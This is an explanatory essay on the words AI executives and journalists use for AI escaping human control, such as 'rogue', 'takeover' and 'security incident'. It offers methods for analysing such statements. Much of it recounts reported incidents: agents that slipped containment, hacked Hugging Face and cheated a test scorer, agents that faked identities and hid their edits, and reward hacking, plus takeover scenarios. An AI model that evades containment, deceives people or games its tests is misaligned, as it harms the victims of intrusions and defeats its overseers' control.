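# The words technology executives use for AI that escapes human control

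## The danger the words refer to, and the executives who use them

Several of the people who run the largest artificial intelligence companies have said publicly for years that the technology they sell could escape human control, but they use very different words for this danger. One executive speaks of "autonomy risks", another of "a new digital species", and another of "unintended consequences". A listener who hears only one of these phrases will get a particular idea of what might happen and what would cause it.

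The worry is older than the companies. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. Less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would seek their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Alex Veiga of the Associated Press recalls both warnings in ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), written after a September weekend when the heads of two leading companies had each called for slower progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) could be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Veiga found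 no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come. Without an agreed estimate, outsiders depend heavily on how the people closest to the systems describe them.

### Misaligned AI and three other dangers

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system instead of writing its aims into it line by line. During training, the system produces many outputs, a procedure scores them, and software adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This strengthens whatever tendencies earn high scores, which may not be the ones the developers had in mind. For example, a system trained to write software that passes a set of tests may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, because both score well.

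An AI system that pursues an aim nobody gave it is a nuisance when it is weak, but a capable agent can do real damage. It may also have a reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from achieving its aim.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in internal testing. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three other organizations during tests. ABC11's report describes these as cases of AI "going rogue", which Veiga defines as taking action beyond the task the AI was asked to perform. This differs from misalignment, which is about a system's aims, because an action beyond the task doesn't establish what the system was aiming for. Some observers pointed out that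 people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but both companies say the models acted on their own.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as their tool. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Next to the Hugging Face case the deed looks much the same, since in both an AI system takes part in a break-in. What differs is whose purpose the break-in served. Altman drew this line himself in a blog post of February 2023, which Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, quotes alongside fourteen of his other remarks. "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", he wrote, and he added that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could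 do so too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.)

In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails at its task, and nothing suggests that it is pursuing another goal. A familiar example is a chatbot that invents an answer. Altman warned users in an ABC News interview that ChatGPT will "confidently state things as if they were facts that are entirely made up".

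Social disruption can occur even when AI works as its makers intended and its users mean no harm, because the combined effect of many such uses can still hurt people. For example, a company that replaces its call center workers with software that does the job isn't misusing the software, but those workers still lose their jobs. Altman told the New Yorker Radio Hour that he expected a lot of customer service and data entry jobs to disappear "pretty quickly".

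These dangers overlap. If training rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance, an invented answer could fairly be called a small case of misalignment. A criminal might direct an agent at one target and see it go on to others, so that what began as misuse becomes a different danger. The four labels are still good enough to sort most of what executives say, provided the executive is specific enough about the danger.

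Executives often don't say which danger they mean. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." That could describe a system that pursues its own ends, a hacker with a capable assistant, a chatbot that invents a medical dose, or a town that loses its largest employer. A senator who took him to mean invented answers would want better testing. One who thought of hackers would ask who gets access to the models, and one who thought of jobs would consider unemployment insurance. Only a senator who heard a warning about misaligned AI would have reason to ask whether companies should build the most capable systems at all before they know how to control them.

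Even language that is clear about the size of a harm can leave its cause unclear. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. A misaligned system might cause extinction, but so might a person who used AI to design a lethal disease.

The distinction also matters when comparing a company's statements over time, because a fair comparison uses statements about the same danger. The remarks by Altman that Shin gathered touch on all four dangers, even though he made most of them within a few months. A reader who compared his darkest remark from 2023 with a mild one about jobs from a later year would see a large drop in alarm, but the difference might only reflect what the interviewer had asked about.

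### "Superintelligence" in two senses

In the AI industry, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, though developers' definitions vary somewhat. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The word describes a level of ability and doesn't specify a danger. Altman's February 2023 blog post named two: a misaligned superintelligent system and an autocratic regime with a superintelligent system at its command. The word often appears in warnings about control because a misaligned system far more capable than people would be very hard to stop. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and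 more capable than humans in every field".

Since September 2026 the US government has used the same word for something much broader. The White House's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, the order takes its definition from an existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition seems to include programs that recommend films. President Trump has called the new term "much more accurate" and people who keep using the old one "the enemy".

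Governments have adopted the change unevenly. A State Department page on the AI supply chain uses both terms, and half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it. In print, the spelling usually shows which meaning is intended, since the industry tends to write one word and the order uses two, with capitals. The terms sound the same in a speech or an interview, so an executive who says "superintelligence" at the White House in late 2026 may mean either a machine that outthinks everyone alive or the company's current product.

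### The companies and their leaders

Six companies account for most of the wording discussed here. Some have changed leaders or names, so readers need to know who spoke for which company, and when.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Musk left its board in 2018. Altman has been chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed and then reinstated him. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 with former colleagues and has been its chief executive ever since. Any change since 2021 in the wording used by either company's chief executive is therefore not due to a new person taking the job.

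Google DeepMind is harder to follow because its name and leadership have changed. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with another of its research groups under the present name. Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google restructured the lab that month after model delays and a string of prominent departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now leads the lab as senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* (Hürriyet Daily News) adds that Hassabis gave up daily operations and became the lab's chair. He can still speak for Google DeepMind, but since August 2026 he does so as its chair and no longer runs it.

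Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, has led Microsoft AI since March 2024. This division builds Microsoft's own models and assistants. What he said or wrote before taking that job, including his 2023 book on AI, is not evidence of Microsoft's position. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also speaks about AI on the company's behalf.

Mark Zuckerberg has been chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, since he founded the company in 2004. Wang, its chief AI officer, also speaks about AI escaping human control, and the two may use different terms.

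Musk's AI company has had three names. He founded it in 2023 as xAI, and in early 2026 it merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the change to SpaceXAI that July, five months after the merger. The second change followed the federal order. On October 4, a user on X asked Musk about swapping "AI" for "SI", and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change," according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The unit was using the name SpaceXSI by November 30, when it announced a rebranding of its coding tools, as Faisal (2026) described in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*. Statements under all three names come from the same business, headed by Musk. He adopted "SI" from the government's new vocabulary, so the name doesn't indicate that the company has built a superintelligence.

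### Six phrases and three questions

The table gives one dated use of each of six expressions. Many people have used most of them, and the person listed is not necessarily the first. Five entries come from executives, including two from Altman. The sixth, "rogue", is a journalist's wording from a report on what the executives had said.

| Phrase | Speaker | Date and occasion |
|---|---|---|
| "lights-out for all of us" | Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023, interview with StrictlyVC |
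| "unintended consequences" | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | January 2024, World Economic Forum in Davos |
| "a new digital species" | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | April 2024, TED talk |
| "loss of control" | Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2025, Federal Reserve conference |
| "autonomy risks" | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, essay |
| "rogue AI" (as "going rogue") | Alex Veiga, Associated Press | September 2026, news report |

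A reader can ask three questions about any of these phrases, or about a new one. Does it present the AI as the one acting? Is it vague enough that a listener could mistake a warning about misaligned AI for a remark about hackers, faulty products or lost jobs? Has the company changed its wording since it last spoke about the same danger? A reader can answer the first two from the statement itself, with some attention to grammar, but the third also requires the company's earlier statements, with their dates and the speakers' names.

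## How to test what a statement says about the AI

A reader can use five steps to determine whether a statement presents the AI as the one acting and how clearly it names the danger. The steps follow a fixed order because an early mistake makes the later ones unreliable. For instance, someone who starts from a headline may carefully analyze a word that the executive never used.

### Five steps

The first step is to find the speaker's own words. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that the company had said its models "went rogue". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed the same phrase to the company's blog post. But the post (OpenAI, 2026), whose title refers to a "security incident",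 doesn't contain the word "rogue". Similarly, in September, Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Dario Amodei had cautioned about "swarms of rogue AI agents", but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote "such a swarm". Anyone who relied on these paraphrases to track the two companies' vocabulary would record uses of "rogue" that never happened, though the paraphrases aren't absurd. It also helps to note the date of the version, since companies revise their pages. OpenAI added two updates to its July post within eight days.

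The next step is to find the verb that reports the harm and identify who or what performs the action. The model does the copying in "the model copied itself", but "control was lost" omits who lost it. Only the verb that reports the harm counts here, even if the statement contains others. For example, an executive who says "AI is advancing quickly, and some jobs will disappear" makes AI the subject of "is advancing" but gives no cause for the loss of jobs.

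The next step is to mark the cause as the AI's own aims, human misuse, or unstated. The subject of the verb isn't enough to identify the cause, since "The AI stole the files" could describe either a misaligned system or one that a hacker had told to steal them. If the surrounding sentences don't make the cause clear, the right mark is "unstated", even if the meaning feels obvious. Altman's remark to the Senate about the technology going "quite wrong" gets that mark.

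The fourth step is to write down the harm and its size. "Lights-out for all of us" means everyone would be harmed, but doesn't specify how. "Unprecedented" doesn't indicate size, because the first event of its kind can be small. A reader should also separate damage that has occurred from damage the speaker forecasts, since the two often appear in the same paragraph. For example, Amodei writes that the Hugging Face case did minimal economic damage, and then that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

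The last step is to identify which claim each hedge applies to. Hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "could", "seems" or "in my opinion". Amodei's "it's my worry that" applies to his forecast about a future swarm. He expressed much less doubt about what the agents had already done, but a listener who remembers only the worry may forget that.

### How a sentence loses its actor

English has several ways to report an act without saying who did it. The passive voice makes the actor optional. "The model copied the files" becomes "the files were copied by the model", and the writer can then drop "by the model". Turning a verb into an abstract noun, such as "intruded" into "an intrusion", lets the writer leave out the victim and the date as well as the intruder. The sentence then needs a new verb, and the usual choices ("occurred", "took place", "we had") are harmless.

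The table takes an invented event through these changes.

| Sentence | What a listener still learns |
|---|---|
| The model copied itself to an outside server. | Who acted, what it did and where the copy went |
| The model was copied to an outside server. | What happened and where |
| Unauthorized copying occurred. | Someone or something copied something without permission |
| Control was lost. | Somebody no longer directs something |
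| There was an incident. | Something happened |

The second sentence leaves out who copied the model, and most listeners would assume a person did, because engineers copy models between servers all the time. "Control was lost" also differs from the others because it describes the situation people end up in, whereas copying is a single act that can happen without a loss of control, and vice versa.

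The test is whether a listener could tell, from the words alone, who or what did the harmful thing. Readers can use grammar to decide where to look, but it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI wrote in July that the incident "was driven by a combination of OpenAI models", a passive construction that makes the models' part in it clear. "AI poses risks" is active, yet it doesn't describe the AI doing anything.

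Readers can run the same check on the people involved, because a statement can use active verbs for what the AI did and still leave out who made the human decisions. In OpenAI's July post, the models "identified and exploited" a security flaw, but the usual safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", and the sentence doesn't identify who decided that. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, is more direct in one place ("we did not extend" the safeguards to all internal evaluations) but returns to the passive shortly afterwards ("These protections were not applied").

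### Euphemism, vagueness and jargon

A mild word counts as a euphemism only if a plainer word existed, the speaker had used that word elsewhere for the same thing, and the mild word makes the thing sound less harmful. The second condition is the hardest to check because it takes an archive of the speaker's statements, but it is also the most important, because it shows that the speaker knew the plainer word and considered it accurate. Without it, a critic could accuse anyone of euphemism just by thinking of a harsher word.

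Suppose a company writes in a technical report that a model "deceived its testers", but describes "unexpected communication patterns" in its press release on the same tests. This example would meet all three criteria. A writer who uses "intrusion" in one paragraph and "break-in" in the next is only avoiding repetition. That example would fail because neither word is noticeably softer.

Vagueness is a different fault from euphemism. A vague expression covers too many cases, and it can still be frightening. Altman's Senate remark was vague about the danger but didn't play it down at all. A reader can correct a euphemism by substituting a plainer word, but that may not be possible with a vague warning until the speaker says which danger it was about.

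Jargon that is exact and clear at a research conference can work as a euphemism on the evening news. In its July post, OpenAI wrote that the models had run with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning that they were less likely than usual to turn down requests for hacking. A security researcher would understand this immediately, but many other people would miss its meaning. "Reward hacking", the term for earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, could soften "cheating" if it stood alone. In August, though, OpenAI wrote that agents were "attempting to cheat" and gave the technical term afterwards.

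Even a clear euphemism doesn't prove that the speaker meant to mislead. A lawyer may have asked for a neutral word while the facts were uncertain, or the writer may have followed industry custom or not given the word much thought. Any of these would produce the same sentence as a deliberate attempt to calm the public. To show intent, a critic would need evidence beyond the finished wording, such as a draft with the plainer word struck out or an instruction to staff. Without it, a reader can fairly conclude only that the wording is milder than the company's own description elsewhere.

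### Checking one reader against another

These steps call for judgment, and one person's judgment may be unusual, so two people usually mark the same sentences separately and compare the results. For example, each person might mark 50 sentences as "AI acts" or "AI does not act".

| | Second reader: AI acts | Second reader: AI does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: AI acts | 18 | 6 | 24 |
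| First reader: AI does not act | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

They agree on 18 + 22 = 40 sentences, or 0.80 of the total. That looks good, but two people who marked at random would also agree fairly often. If the readers had kept their totals and scattered their marks blindly, both would have chosen "AI acts" with probability 24/50 × 22/50, about 0.21, and both would have chosen "AI does not act" with probability 26/50 × 28/50, about 0.29. Together that makes 0.50. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

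kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.60, the two readers clearly share a rule but apply it somewhat differently. The first finds the AI acting in 48 percent of the sentences and the second in 44 percent. If a study reported those same percentages for two rival companies, the whole difference could come from who read the sentences.

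The ten disputed sentences are probably the most useful result of the exercise, because they tend to expose gaps in the rule. For example, it may be unclear whether an incident "driven by" models counts as the models acting. Once the readers have fixed the rule, they should test it on new sentences. They have already discussed the old ones, so retesting on those will overstate how well they agree.

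Kappa can be low even when readers mostly agree if one answer is rare, and "AI acts" may well be rare in corporate prose. For example, if both readers mark the same one sentence out of 50 as "AI acts", agree that 45 others don't qualify, and split on the remaining four, two each way, they agree 92 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 89 percent agreement, so kappa is only about 0.29. It's therefore better to publish the full table along with kappa. Kappa also doesn't show whether the readers are right, since two people can share a misunderstanding.

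### AnthroScore

Marking by hand is slow, and a company may publish thousands of pages. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) automatically measures how far a text presents a thing as if it were a person. It relies on the English use of "he" and "she" for people and "it" for objects.

The program finds every sentence that mentions the thing in question, say "the system", and blanks out the mention. A language model trained to guess missing words then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill the blank. The program adds up the probabilities for the human pronouns, does the same for the non-human ones, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

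A = log (P_human / P_non-human)

A text's score is the average of A over all such sentences. A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human ones are about 2.7 times as likely. In a hypothetical case where the human pronouns had a combined probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the ratio would be 3 and A would be about 1.1.

Two of the researchers tested whether the scores match what people perceive by marking 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.87 after two rounds. Sentences they judged to treat a thing as human were significantly more likely to score above average. This supports using the measure on large collections, but it doesn't make the score of any one sentence reliable. The average score in their random sample was −3.28, which means non-human pronouns were roughly 27 times as likely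 as human ones. A sentence that scores −1 is therefore unusually humanlike, even though its score is negative.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 research abstracts and almost 14,000 news headlines about research papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, which is consistent with the problem with "rogue" described above.

AnthroScore scores only sentences that mention the AI, which is a large limitation when the question is who acts. "Control was lost" gets no score. A company could remove its models from every sentence about harm, and the program would still average the remaining sentences.

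It also measures resemblance to a person rather than action. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a model that "struggles" with a task sounds human without having much power over anything. One of their examples, which says that large language models "don't actually think", scores high because the words around the blank suit a person, even though the sentence denies the resemblance. A low-scoring example says "our approach" delivers better forecasts, so a thing can be the subject of an active verb and still score low.

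The published version works only for English. Plurals are also difficult because "they" can refer to people or objects, and companies often write "the models". Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the language model was trained on text already full of human metaphors for machines.

The researchers who built the measure were concerned about misleading comparisons between machines and people, and they recommend "the model's performance is poor" over "the model struggles". This is sound advice for a research abstract, but in a warning about misaligned AI, an accurate sentence may need to score high, because the danger is that the system does something. The measure is best used to pick out passages from a large archive for a person to read.

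### One break-in, several wordings

The Hugging Face case is good for practice because the main facts are settled. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it ran them without some of their usual protections. It meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the nonprofit evaluator carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

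People have described these events very differently. On the day of the disclosure, Altman posted, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted by Fatimah). In July, VentureBeat described the models as breaking containment, according to a link in Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026). The table applies the steps to these two descriptions and three later ones.

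| Wording | Who acts | Cause | Harm and size | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "significant security incident" (Altman, July) | Nobody; "we" had it | Unstated | Unspecified; "significant" | None |
| "broke containment" (VentureBeat, July) | The models | Unstated | An escape, no size | None |
| "rogue agent incident" (Berkowitz, September) | An agent, by implication | AI's own aims, on one reading of "rogue" | Unspecified | None |
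| "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack" (METR, August) | The agents | AI's own aims, from the rest of the report | A hack lasting days | None here, many elsewhere |
| "fanatically devoted collective" (Amodei, September) | A swarm of agents | AI's own aims | Attacks on outside targets | "essentially acted as" |

Altman's sentence mentions the models only as the things being evaluated. Companies that have been hacked often announce it in this form, so a reader with no other information might conclude that somebody had broken into OpenAI. The rest of his short post thanked Hugging Face for its partnership and didn't mention what the models had done.

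For OpenAI, "security incident" meets all three conditions for a euphemism. Plainer words existed, and the company used one within a week, when its July 28 update referred to "the Hugging Face intrusion". "Incident" is also clearly softer than "intrusion". The case is weaker for Altman personally, because the plainer word is in the company's post, not his.

But security teams routinely call break-ins "security incidents". Hugging Face, the victim, used the phrase in the title of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which also calls the break-in an "AI-driven intrusion". The company published it before learning that OpenAI was responsible, so it can't have chosen the phrase to protect OpenAI, though it may have wanted to reassure its own customers. Most likely, the phrase is a trade term that sounds milder to the public than to security teams. It still gives a misleading first impression,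 but it's weak evidence of an intent to mislead.

Motive is also hard to infer because dramatic wording could have served OpenAI too. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing an AI as acting by itself draws blame away from OpenAI, since people had chosen to turn the safeguards off. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, suggested in a BBC report carried by Hiru News that OpenAI might be showing off its models' abilities while a rival was getting the attention. If mild words can calm the public and dramatic ones can shift blame or advertise the product, a company's choice of words doesn't reveal its motive.

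OpenAI also used stronger wording than the mild version. The body of the July post described the models as "going to extreme lengths" to pass the test. In August OpenAI opened by stating that its models had "circumvented controls", called the episode a "warning shot", and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The last phrase explicitly rules out misuse. By then the company had learned more, but it also knew that METR was publishing its own findings the same day. Either could explain the change in wording.

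"Broke containment" makes the models the subject of an active verb, and people also use the phrase for escaped germs or leaking reactors. It describes only the escape, though, since agents that left their test environment and then did nothing would also have broken containment. Fortune (2026) included what happened next, reporting in plain terms that the models hacked their way out and then hacked their way into Hugging Face's systems.

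People who mostly agreed about what had happened disagreed about the word "rogue." Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who rejected the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, accepted it if it meant behavior that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. The computer scientist Cal Newport saw no rogue agent. He thought the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness, since the test exists to find out whether such systems can get around restrictions and hack servers.

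Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* responded to this line of thought by arguing that people who worry about misalignment had predicted just this kind of AI, one that does what it was told in ways its makers never wanted. The post also mentions a narrower usage, which reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. The agents in this case would not clearly qualify under that usage.

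The August reports, published after Woodward and Newport gave their opinions, weaken the claim that the agents were only following instructions. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The evidence better supports what Newport and Cools said about the company. OpenAI conceded that its monitors for the models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations, and that an internal team had seen early signs of trouble in late May.

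Carelessness of this kind doesn't fit any of the three marks for cause. It isn't misuse, because nobody used the AI as a tool for harm, and marking the cause "unstated" would lose information, so a reader should record it separately. One sentence can state both the AI's part and the company's: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems after OpenAI tested them with reduced safeguards and too little monitoring.

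METR describes what the agents did bluntly ("hack", "attack", "cheat") but is cautious about why they did it. It says the agents "seemed primarily motivated by" wanting to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than by wanting to steal the answers. The caution is reasonable, since the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and used AI tools they describe as often unreliable to read much of them.

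METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR edited the report's "emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing the company's comments. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced some of its choices. This limits the report's value for comparing wordings, because OpenAI had some influence on the tone of even the most independent account.

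In Amodei's phrase, "collective" comes from the agents, which OpenAI reported sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". "Fanatically devoted" describes a feeling, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some agents did put the group ahead of their own scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint investigation, describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs on purpose so that others could learn how the scorer worked. But what these agents gave up was a test run, and agents that helped find a general way to cheat could also benefit from it. OpenAI found other agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and some that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. "Fanatically devoted" fits the most committed agents better than it fits the whole group.

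Amodei hedged by writing that the swarm "essentially acted as" a fanatically devoted collective, which describes the agents' behavior and leaves open whether they felt anything. Franzen, reporting on the essay the same day, omitted the hedge and wrote that Amodei "describes them as" such a collective.

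## Terms that make the AI an actor or a living being

"Rogue AI", "AI takeover", "digital species" and "alien mind" all focus on the AI itself. "Rogue AI" and "AI takeover" describe something harmful that an AI does, while "digital species" and "alien mind" describe what sort of being it is and leave open whether it does any harm. A new species, for example, could be harmless. Listeners who hear the last two terms have to infer any danger themselves, and those who already fear AI will infer more of it than those who don't.

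### How "rogue" went from catastrophe to everyday error

In ordinary English, a rogue is a member of a group who breaks its rules. A rogue trader, for example, works for a bank and makes bets the bank has forbidden. The word has meant some kind of scoundrel since the 15th century, according to Shea, in *We're Going Rogue*, an article for the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster. "Going rogue" dates from the 1920s, when people said it of elephants. Merriam-Webster's *Rogue* entry still explains the adjective by comparison with a rogue elephant, which is "isolated, dangerous, or uncontrollable". The phrase has since gained a milder political sense, close to "acting like a maverick", which Shea links to *Going Rogue*, the 2009 memoir by Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska.

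In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio formally defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can therefore meet the definition before it has harmed anyone.

Bengio argued that people could build such a system. Brains are biological machines, he reasoned, so a machine could have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could read faster and pool what all its copies had learned. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and a superintelligent system whose goals didn't strictly include human well-being would be potentially rogue. If asked to fix climate change, for instance, it might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions hadn't made clear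 what counts as harm. Bengio conceded that such harm wasn't certain, but he replied that nobody yet knew how to align such a system well enough, and that its advantage in power could magnify even a slight misalignment.

The ordinary meaning of "rogue" requires a broken rule, but Bengio's definition also covers an AI that does exactly what its maker wants. He thought the quickest route to a rogue AI would be for a person with the right skills to build one in order to destroy humanity.

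The Center for AI Safety soon took up the term. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarized Bengio's worry as AI agents that "pursue goals in conflict with human values", which shifts the emphasis from the harm to the system's goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) then made "rogue AIs" one of the center's four categories of risk, alongside malicious use, competition between developers, and accidents inside organizations. Rogue AIs differ from the other three because the cause lies within the system, which pursues "goals against our interests".

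The categories of malicious use and rogue AIs overlap in one place. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues write that people "could intentionally create rogue AIs", and they give the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built from an open-source project about a month after the release of GPT-4 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. The category "rogue AIs" therefore covers systems that are hard to control, but a particular rogue AI may come from a person who wanted one. Both 2023 works are about catastrophe, and some security writing still uses "rogue AI" for threats on that scale. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a powerful rogue AI could become "a novel class of threat actor" and threaten the United States as a hostile state might.

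Under the Associated Press definition from September 2026, any action beyond the assigned task counts as "going rogue", even if it does no harm. In the same ABC11 report, Alex Veiga mentions the risk of AI systems "going rogue in a dangerous way", which implies that they can also go rogue harmlessly.

Other writers had already used "go rogue" to describe AI systems. In August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advised businesses on containing failures and recovering from mistakes. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes The New York Times using "went rogue" for OpenAI systems that had tried to break into government and university websites. Three days after the Times, The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026) used the phrase for agents that had interacted with websites "in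 unexpected ways".

*Sapien* (2026), a technical paper on controlling agents, defines "rogue actions" as inappropriate uses of software tools that diverge from what the user intended. In one example, an agent failed to find something in a search, so it collected a website owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. The definition also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. An agent hijacked this way follows the attacker's instructions, so "rogue" here includes some cases of misuse.

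The table applies three of these meanings to the same cases.

| Case | Could cause a catastrophe (Bengio) | Pursues goals against people's interests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Acts beyond its task (Veiga, in ABC11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends unsolicited emails after a failed search | No | Hardly | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not, at their level of ability | Arguably | Yes |
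| A system kills millions because its owner told it to | Yes | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the news definition includes trivial errors, which the older ones don't. But it excludes an AI that obeys an order to kill, which was Bengio's most immediate worry. Someone who learned the word from researchers could therefore read about the emails and imagine a catastrophe, while someone used to the news definition could think a warning about rogue AI was about minor errors.

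How many incidents count as rogue also depends on the definition. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) cites a late September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. A large share of these might count as rogue behavior under a generous reading of Veiga's definition, but quite possibly none would under Bengio's.

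Higgins, a journalist, would also put it at zero, for a different reason. He argues that "rogue" implies independently deciding to do something prohibited, which the agents in the September reports had not done. OpenAI had assigned them routine data collection, and they used hacking techniques when they couldn't otherwise get the data from websites. Higgins infers that OpenAI hadn't prohibited this. His evidence is a post by Altman about a review of the agents' internet access, but the post doesn't describe the rules, so the inference is weak. His other objection, which Cools also raised, is stronger: the word shifts responsibility. A bank that reports a rogue trader presents itself as partly the victim, and an AI company that reports a rogue agent can do the same.

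Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), also rejects the word, as an "unhelpful" anthropomorphism made for headlines. But the incidents he describes are hard to explain as mere faults, because a broken program doesn't usually hide what it has done. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another case, OpenAI's agents posed as the administrator of a wiki by registering a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter in it. This behavior fits the rule-breaking sense of "rogue" fairly well, although it doesn't show that the agents felt or resented anything.

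### "AI takeover"

"AI takeover" describes an outcome in which control passes from people to AI systems. The term identifies AI as the actor, but a speaker can use it without specifying what the AI takes control of or how.

The things an AI is said to take over vary widely. One of the doomsday scenarios in Veiga's report is a superintelligence that controls people "instead of vice versa", which would be a takeover of the world. Amodei's September warning was about a takeover of the internet. Techdirt describes OpenAI's agents as "taking over" an old, little-read German-language wiki, which they used as a message board. "AI takeover" can also mean that managers have replaced their companies' staff with software.

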